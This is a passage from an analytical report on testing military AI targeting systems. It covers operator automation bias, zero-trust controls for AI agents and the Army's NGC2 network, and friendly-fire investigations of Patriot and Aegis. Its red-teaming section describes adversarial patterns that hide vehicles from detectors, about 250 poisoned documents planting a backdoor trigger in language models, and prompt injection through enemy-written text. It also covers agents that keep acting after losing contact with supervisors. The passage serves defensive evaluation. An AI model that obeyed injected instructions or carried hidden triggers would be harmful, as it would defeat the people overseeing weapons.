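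Surveys are easier to run than experiments and can reach people who could not take part in a simulated battle. Kahn and colleagues summarise surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) and Lushenko (2025), which found that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

Stated trust in AI is a weak guide to behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.61 among the West Point cadets and 0.59 among the civilians, yet the civilians changed their answers far more often. Asking whether AI was more accurate than humans separated the two groups better. Among civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Surveys may therefore be more useful when they ask about accuracy at a particular task than about AI in general,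 though a difference between two groups is weak evidence for that.

People may also misjudge how much advice influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical dilemmas, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, or the advice may have influenced them without their noticing. To find out, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without the advice.

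Trust grew during DASH 3, according to Henley. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived sceptical and came to trust the tools more after finding that some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions". That is a reasonable response to a useful first draft, but a commander cannot infer from it whether Nguyen's colleagues could find the faulty part of a plan in one minute. Stated trust may better predict whether people will use a system at all. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it was dangerous.

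### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training with the specific system is the most obvious remedy. The West Point results are consistent with training helping, but the cadets had learned about AI in general and had not practiced with this adviser's mistakes. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey proposed starting with narrow decisions, so that people can tell whether an output makes sense. He compared this to drivers who ignore a navigation app until they have regretted it ten or fifteen times.

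Drivers find out when a navigation app is wrong because they end up in the traffic jam, but an officer who approves a strike may never find out who was in the building. Training can supply that feedback if instructors know the right answers and include cases in which the machine is wrong, so that trainees learn where it fails as well as how often it succeeds. The training also has to keep up with changes to the software. On the same panel, Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the Air Force needs to be able to update the mission software on uncrewed aircraft overnight or between sorties.

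Designers could also show operators how uncertain the machine is. The experiments offer limited support for this, because they described in words how well tested the adviser was and did not give a confidence figure for each aircraft. Calling the AI extensively tested made Horowitz and Kahn's participants change their answers more often, but by less than two percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, so a warning might work better with trained users. But a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, and the classifier may well assign high confidence to a decoy that fools it.

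Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the truck beside the wood, the original images and a second sensor's view would therefore be more useful to the operator than a paragraph in which the software justifies its choice.

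These experiments did not test whether a forced delay prevents hasty approval. Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder AI rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with aircraft that were harder to see, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a minimum delay of five seconds, which is shorter than the seven seconds participants had in the fastest rounds, when they only had to compare a few features of one aircraft. A longer wait would help if the operator had other evidence to examine during it, but would change little if the operator saw only a label and a button.

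The most ambitious remedy is the dog-handler model, which Wood supports with philosophical argument rather than a trial. The model emphasises long practice with one system, which fits the evidence that people's general attitudes towards AI poorly predict how they rely on a particular machine. Wood also points out that trust depends on the mission. An army fighting another army could rely on a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force might find untrustworthy.

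A direct test would assign some crews to one system for several months and rotate others among different systems, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad proposals. If the crews that stayed with one system rejected more of the bad proposals without rejecting more of the good ones, that would support Wood's idea. The later stage of Wood's proposal, in which people come to see these systems as collaborators, calls for some caution. Holbrook and colleagues' participants put slightly more trust in the most human-like robot, though they had no good reason to trust it.

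### What human approval is worth as a safeguard

Suppose a targeting system proposes 1,000 targets and 30 of them are wrong, the same error rate as the best DASH 3 tool. An operator who catches 90% of the errors lets three wrong targets through. One who catches 20% lets 24 through, only six fewer than with no operator, but both operators satisfy a rule that a human must approve every attack.

Laziness doesn't adequately explain the second result. If 97 proposals in 100 are sound, even a diligent operator can see hardly any errors in a whole shift. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining errors. If a system's error rate fell from 10%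 to 3% while the share of errors that operators caught fell from 80% to a third, about 20 wrong targets in every 1,000 proposals would still get through.

Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from their own combat system. By contrast, the Patriot crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 had a system that misidentified its targets. A test that counts only how many bad proposals operators reject would give a top score to operators who reject everything, so testers also need to count how many good proposals they reject.

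Testers can estimate how often a crew misses an AI system's errors by planting errors in realistic exercises. By the 3/*n* rule, a crew that catches all of 30 independent planted errors probably misses no more than one in ten. If only 3% of proposals are wrong, an exercise needs about 1,000 proposals to include 30 errors. Making half the proposals wrong would be quicker, but operators would soon notice and become more alert than in real use. The crew also needs its normal workload, because the result may not hold when targets arrive twice as fast. Pace also matters outside exercises, since US Central Command reportedly used AI tools in the Iran war to get targets to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

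Speed also limits how closely a commander can examine a plan before approving it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe how commanders keep control through back briefings, in which subordinates explain their routes, risks and timing in detail and answer the commander's questions. A staff officer could present a machine-made plan in the same way if the attack is hours away. With 300 options for each problem, though, the staff could brief only a few, and software would probably choose which ones.

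If a system allows 20 seconds per decision, testers need to measure what share of its errors operators catch at that pace before the commander counts the operator as a safeguard. Until they have, they should estimate the number of wrongful attacks as if the operator approved everything.

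## Security assessments of access to sensors, spectrum and computing

An operator can catch a bad target only if the information on the screen is genuine. An intruder who changes a truck's coordinates, or takes over the software that assigns weapons, could defeat both a careful operator and a well-tested model. Security assessors therefore check which people and programs can use each part of a system, then try to get past the controls that restrict access.

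### Permissions, signatures and logs

Access control starts from least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends separate roles for AI agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". Each agent should also have its own cryptographic identity. In the hunt for a truck carrying missiles, the roles might be divided like this:

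| Request | Program allowed to make it | What a separate check looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Read the drone's video | Image reader | A current assignment to this mission |
| Move the drone's camera | Sensor manager | Continued cover of areas that someone must watch |
| Propose the truck as a target | Planner | Links to the original images |
| Fire the launcher | Fire-control program | An officer's approval of this target, still in date |

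Someone who takes over the image reader could then send the planner false reports, but could not move the camera or fire the launcher.

Zero trust applies such checks to every request, including those from inside the network. The DoW CIO's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* describes it as a move from trusted networks and devices to "continuous authentication and fine-grained policy enforcement". (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) A request to fire might go through these steps:

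1. The fire-control program signs the request with its own secret key.
2. A separate program checks the signature and looks up what the fire-control program may do at that moment.
3. It compares the request with limits on area, time and ammunition.
4. It looks for an officer's approval that names this target.
5. It passes the order to the launcher and records it in a log that the fire-control program cannot edit.

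A system needs to look up permissions afresh because they can go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a customer-support agent that keeps using permissions from start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components. Tying each approval to one target also makes it harder for an attacker to exploit a "confused deputy", a trusted program that the attacker tricks into using its wider permissions.

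If an engagement involves 20 requests and checking permission for each takes 50 milliseconds, the checks add one second. That matters little in a 20-second kill chain, but it is a fifth of the time a ship's gun has to stop a missile. The checks may also need a radio link to the computer that stores the permissions. If jamming cuts the link, the launcher can refuse every request and leave its unit undefended, or it can rely on stored permissions that an attacker may have stolen. One compromise is to store permissions that expire within minutes and cover only defensive fire.

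Digital signatures also protect software. A developer's computer reduces the program to a short fingerprint and signs it with a secret key. The launcher recalculates the fingerprint and does not load the program if it differs from the signed one. This detects tampering after release, but it does not show that the original program was free of flaws. Buyers also need to know what software they have. The DoD Inspector General (2025) recommended that the department's components identify all the third-party software they use and collect security statements from its suppliers.

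Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, usually after the weapon has fired. They are less useful when an attacker works through a trusted agent, because the entries then look legitimate.

The Pentagon is still putting zero-trust controls in place. It set 91 zero-trust outcomes for its information technology to meet by fiscal 2027 and 61 more by fiscal 2032, according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*. The DoW CIO's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) gives notional dates of 2030 and 2033 for operational technology (computers that run physical equipment) and lists weapon systems without a date. Mitchell's *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the department was still looking for a company to prototype its department-wide identity system.

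Weak maintenance can undermine a good design. The DoW Inspector General (2026) warned that irregular scans and slow repairs could let an adversary move through the department's network to sensitive mission data. In December, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) reported a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud-computing platform. We cannot tell from the breach alone whether zero-trust checks failed or the intruder found a part of the system that lacked them.

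### The Army's memo on its battlefield network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and said it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk".

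*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports findings that any authorised user could open every application and all data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

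Scanning tools often flag code that an attacker could not exploit, so those counts do not mean there were more than 600 ways to break in, though an attacker needs only one flaw that works. The missing logs made the other problems worse because the Army would have had trouble finding out if someone had already misused the open access. The lack of a known breach was therefore not reassuring. Chiulli warned that an enemy could gain "persistent undetectable access".

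The memo also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted in Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the assessment had helped the Army and the supplier sort through the vulnerabilities and put mitigations in place. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns it raised. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This is consistent with the memo, because the vulnerability counts came from other companies' applications. However, it does not settle who could see what, which depends on how the whole system is configured.

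Assessments of prototypes are meant to find such faults, and waiting for perfect software also carries risks. An Army official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". But the defence bill for fiscal 2026 included a provision to withhold half of NGC2's funding until the Army gave details of procurement, testing and fielding, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

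By August 2026 the Army had described a stricter process. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that each went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews. During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it. This safeguard is useful, but an enemy who learned to trigger it could deprive a commander of a tool during a battle. Vendors also redesigned the login because soldiers wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles had to type long passwords repeatedly.

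These accounts come mostly from officials in charge of the system and do not give the number of serious flaws that remain. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, examined NGC2's schedule and costs, not its security. It notes that the Army, in evaluating a test held in January and February 2026, left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the corps began receiving the system in September.

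Testers could check for the access problem described in the memo more completely than they can check an image classifier. If NGC2 had 50 kinds of user and 200 kinds of data, a program could try all 10,000 combinations after every update. For each one, it would check that the system granted or refused access correctly and logged the attempt. These tests would still miss an intruder using an officer's stolen login, or a flaw that bypasses the permissions.

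### Deliberate attacks on sensors, data and agents

In a red-team test, people play the enemy and attack the system. They can target the scene in front of a sensor, the training data, or the text an agent reads.

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme produced tools for testing defences against such attacks. One is APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patterns designed to make object detectors report things that were not there. Changes in distance, light and viewing angle made it hard to keep the patterns effective, but some still worked, occasionally even against detectors they had not been designed to fool. The photographs show everyday settings, so they give no error rate for a drone detecting military vehicles.

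SABER, a later DARPA programme, aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in operational conditions. Moving from photographs to whole systems is important because a system usually combines many images before it acts. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 60% of video frames, and a drone examines ten frames. A second pattern makes a truck appear where there is none in 10% of frames. If the frames are independent, the attacks succeed this often:

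| Frames that must show a truck | Real truck stays hidden | False truck gets reported |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 0.6% | 65% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 17% | 7% |

A stricter rule makes it easier to hide a truck and harder to fake one. But consecutive frames are rarely independent. If a pattern works from one angle and the drone keeps that angle, the truck could stay hidden in all ten frames 60% of the time. A red team should therefore report how often the mission failed as well as how often the detector was wrong about an image.

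Poisoned training data is harder to find because the model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed was about the same for the largest models as for the smallest, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data. The planted behaviour was harmless, as the models only produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in their input.

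This result concerns language models, not the image detectors in most weapons, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data. But it suggests that a developer cannot assume poisoned data is harmless because it makes up a tiny fraction of the total. Ordinary tests are unlikely to help, since a system can go through 30,000 encounters without a failure and still respond to a trigger that appeared in none of them. Developers also need records of where each item of training data came from and who changed it.

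An attacker can also hide instructions in text that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate describes phishing emails that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A military agent that summarises captured documents or intercepted messages would read text that an enemy wrote, perhaps in order to plant such instructions.

In a public competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 AI agents in simulated civilian tasks. More than 60,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, a success rate of about 3%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Newer models may resist better, but even a low success rate per attempt leaves a system poorly protected against an enemy who can send thousands of messages.

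Filters can catch some hidden instructions, and restricted permissions limit the damage from the rest. The agent that reads enemy documents could have no access to weapons and pass on only fixed fields, such as a location, a vehicle type and a time. This would keep a hidden instruction to fire from reaching the next agent, but the fields could still contain a false location, so someone still has to compare the location with other evidence.

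### When software chooses its own transmissions

A radio can do harm by interfering with other signals, even if nobody has broken into it. Suppose a commander 10 km from a receiver sends an order at 10 watts while a friendly drone 100 metres from the receiver transmits on the same frequency at 1 watt. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. The drone is 100 times closer, so its signal would be 10,000 times stronger at equal power. Because the drone transmits at a tenth of the power, its signal arrives 1,000 times stronger than the commander's order.

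A drone that listens before transmitting can still interfere with friendly radios, because it can detect radios that are transmitting but not those silently waiting for a message on the same frequency.

Transmissions can also reveal a unit's position. If an enemy receiver 10 km away measures the direction of a signal to within two degrees, the transmitter lies within about 350 metres of the estimated line. A second receiver to one side gives another line, and the two cross near the unit. In open space, reducing the transmitter's power to a hundredth cuts the enemy's detection range to about a tenth, but friendly radios lose range in the same proportion.

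DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ran from 2016 to 2019, tested whether radios could share frequencies without people assigning them. Teams wrote software for networks of radios that competed in Colosseum, an emulator that could reproduce the interactions of up to 256 wireless devices. To reward cooperation, the rules gave every team the lowest score if any network in a match fell below a minimum level of performance, so crowding out a neighbour also lowered a team's own score. Ten teams reached the final in October 2019, and GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize.

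The contest is good evidence that software can share a crowded band when all the users want to share it. War removes some of the conditions that made this possible. The networks exchanged their positions and frequencies over a separate link, and those messages would be valuable to an enemy who intercepted them. Contestants also had a reason to protect one another's scores, whereas an enemy operating a jammer has no reason to protect other users' communications.

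Recent Army tests have only begun to cover these conditions. Evaluators found NGC2's communications resilient in early 2026, but GAO reports that the test did not stress them to full capacity. The evaluators planned to study in later events how the data layer and the cloud worked together when links were weak, intermittent or missing. At the National Training Center that summer, some soldiers temporarily lost parts of the system because of connectivity problems, according to Axios, and some kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.

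Limits on transmissions are better suited to runtime assurance than limits on targets, because a simple circuit can measure frequency, power and time. Engineers can put that circuit between the AI and the antenna, where it blocks protected frequencies and enforces radio silence regardless of what the AI requests. Testers can order silence at the busiest moment of an exercise and measure how long the last radio takes to stop transmitting.

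A jammer also has to pause regularly so that it can receive an order to stop. If it pauses for 50 milliseconds every second, it loses 5% of its jamming time, and a supervisor's order is delayed by less than a second. This works only if the order is short enough to fit in the pause and the enemy is not jamming the same frequency.

### Limits on processes and new agents

An AI agent can use up computing power even when no one intends harm. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agents that keep replanning and passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. An attacker can cause a similar overload with inputs designed to require as much processing as possible.

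The operating system can cap each agent's memory, processor time, network traffic and number of processes. These limits hold even if the model ignores its instructions, as long as the agent has no permission to change them. On a vehicle's computer, engineers could reserve 40% of the processing power for air defence and let every other program share the rest. To test this, they would start as many agents as the system allows, simulate an incoming missile and check whether air defence still responded on time.

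Limits on new agents have to apply to the whole group. Suppose each agent may start three others. After five generations, one agent has produced 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 more, though none broke the rule. A shared allowance prevents this. If the first agent receives an allowance of 20 and must give part of it to any agent it starts, the total cannot exceed 20.

New agents also need permissions no wider than those of the agent that started them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a register of approved agents, a ban on agents changing their own privileges, and an expiry time whenever one agent delegates work to another. The expiry time determines how long an agent can keep working after losing contact with its supervisor. If permissions last 60 seconds and a kill chain takes 20 seconds, an agent that loses contact could complete three more engagements.

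Even with all these controls, the guidance says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The US National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, helped write the guidance four months after the department announced plans for agents in the kill chain. The guidance is for organisations in general and does not bind commanders, but a programme that gives an agent access to weapons should explain why the guidance does not apply.

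### Chips that prove what they are running

A signature check protects a launcher, but a distant commander or foreign inspector cannot see the result without hardware attestation. As the launcher's computer starts, a protected chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The signature proves which chip sent the response, and the random number proves that the response is new. The inspector then compares the fingerprints with an approved list.

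This establishes which software the chip recorded, not whether that software is safe. A poisoned model on the approved list would pass.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version for countries that do not trust one another. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. This processor could prove statements about the chip's work without revealing the details, or block work that broke agreed rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

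The main use would be in data centres, for example to show that a country had not trained a model above an agreed size. Petrie and colleagues call the use in drones and other weapons "more speculative". A drone's owner might prove that its software contained a certain restriction on attacks without handing over the code.

Blocking is riskier in a weapon than in a data centre. Under the proposal, chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The interval is adjustable, but a unit cut off by jamming or a siege could lose the use of its equipment when it needed it most. A chip that only reported its configuration would avoid this danger, but it could only detect a violation, not prevent it.

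According to the proposal, some version is feasible, but early ones may have to compromise on security. In a companion volume, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough, because chip makers hurry products to market and buyers are poorly placed to judge their security. A country might also hide a weakness in the design. Experts can check a processor's logic mathematically, but physical enclosures are much harder to verify. One remedy is to route everything through two processors built by rival blocs and lock the device if their outputs differ, though both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

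Factories could introduce tampered chips as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If *n* devices are compromised and inspectors sample a fraction *p*, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of detection is 63%. With ten, perhaps enough for a small group of drones, it falls to about 1%. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every tampered chip they examine. The paper also proposes other protections, including cameras in factories and random allocation of chips to customers, and notes that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device.

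Weapons are a further difficulty because their owner keeps them and can open them. A country could show inspectors a drone with an approved chip, then replace the chip when war began. Petrie and colleagues call preventing such a swap, and proving that it has not happened, "a very difficult problem".

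## Investigations of air-defence systems that fired on friendly aircraft

Air-defence systems selected targets at machine speed decades before anyone proposed connecting an AI agent to a launcher, so they have the longest accident record of any such weapons. Most follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, not rules learned from data. Their accidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a neural network will misread an image, but better evidence of problems that a learned system would share, such as identification equipment that does not respond, broken data links and crews with a minute to decide.

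The best-documented accidents involve the US Army's Patriot system, which tracks aircraft and missiles with radar and computers and fires interceptors at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of its engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space, whereas Patriot operates in crowded airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another.

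### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, instantly killing both crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radar signals) coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they queried the object by identification friend or foe (IFF), got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

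Patriot's computer classified objects partly by flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Patriot's software, like that of the Phalanx gun that fired on a falling drone, could meet its specification and still pick the wrong target. Because the rules were fixed, investigators could compare them with the Tornado's flight path. A learned classifier would have no list of criteria to inspect, so investigators would have to replay the radar data through it and vary the inputs.

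IFF failed on both the battery and the aircraft. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission, although ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled both modes on the aircraft.

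The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their drills had covered generic threats instead of false alarms. They also had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The board's published summary does not give the Patriot's firing mode.

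### A false track and an F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By then commanders had added a safeguard. They kept the launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley describes how the safeguard failed:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, and the system reported it as a ballistic missile.
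2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target. There was no missile to find, but it found the F/A-18.

The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. Hawley does not say how long the crews had, but describes ballistic-missile engagements as too complex and too short for people to control directly. Hawley also does not report any IFF reply, though if the track was false, there may have been no aircraft at its position to send one.

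US Central Command's investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. In Hawley's account, the operators were instead shooting at a missile that did not exist, and may never have known the jet was there. Agreement between the three posts did not protect the pilot in either account, perhaps because all three relied on the same faulty track.

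An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because, it said, there was enough evidence after launch to abort the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley is not a neutral judge, having warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 draft, but that warning came 11 years before the accidents and so did not rely on hindsight.

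In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar targeted a US Air Force F-16, and the F-16 fired on the radar (FlightGlobal, 2004).

### Two wrong targets out of eleven

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Crews also held fire on six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

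Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. That rate is closer to the risk that a pilot faced on each flight, but a commander deciding how far to trust a Patriot that is about to fire needs to know the share of its engagements that were against friendly aircraft. That share is much higher because friendly flights outnumbered the Iraqi missiles engaged by more than 4,000 to one. Even if Patriot had shot down only one aircraft in 41,000 flights, one engagement in ten would have been against a friendly aircraft.

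Because of the same ratio, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy. A valid reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply may mean an enemy, a broken transponder or missing codes. If IFF failed on 2% of friendly flights, and there were 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, 80 friendly aircraft would fail to reply for every missile. Patriot also used flight criteria, but these were broad and gave a descending jet little additional protection.

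The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems such as Patriot, the Navy's Aegis and radar aircraft did not share tracks well enough to give crews a common picture. Its third finding was that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

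### What the Army and the RAF changed

In the first major change after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake of the same kind, but there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Hawley writes that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

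Later changes dealt with the crews. The Army added more oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and, reversing its earlier practice, taught operators to question the computer's classifications. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the officers' skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied because of 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. But Hawley reports that the Army did not substantially lengthen training and still moved people out of these jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

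The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. Both measures address a weakness in the existing lost-IFF procedure, which worked only if the crew knew that their IFF had failed.

### The cruiser Gettysburg

More than 20 years later, the US Navy had a similar accident with a different weapon. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

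The carrier group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than *Gettysburg*'s crew expected. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two jets "unknown" and then mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

Several sources of information that could have corrected the crew were unreliable or missing. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the shift changed while the jets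 were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF was faulty.

The Navy's investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. They found the decision to shoot wrong "when measured against the totality of information available", and also faulted the team for failing to help the captain regain an accurate picture. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion across the group. It omits the faulty IFF and Link 16, so someone who read only that summary might conclude that better training would have been enough to prevent the accident.

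*Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. One official told investigators that a joint exercise before the deployment had lasted just two days, which was too short to find problems and try something else.

*Gettysburg* uses Aegis, a highly automated system for tracking and engaging targets, but the published findings do not attribute the decision to fire to automation. A person made that decision using poor information from the automated system, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it. A senior officer told reporters that the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem affected ships across the fleet, and another put the cost of correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident at more than $55 million.

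Time mattered differently here than in the Tornado case. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both launches came within about a minute, so a prompt order might not have saved the second jet, but it would have protected the third.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

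"Air defences" can include fighters as well as missile batteries. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted fighter. Janes described the claim that a single F/A-18 shot down all three F-15s as uncorroborated. If a pilot did fire, these losses are evidence about identifying aircraft in a crowded sky and may have nothing to do with automated air defence.

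On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and a full investigation was still open two days later, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026).

### Which causes tests could have found

The three accidents with published findings had overlapping causes, but different tests would be needed to expose them.

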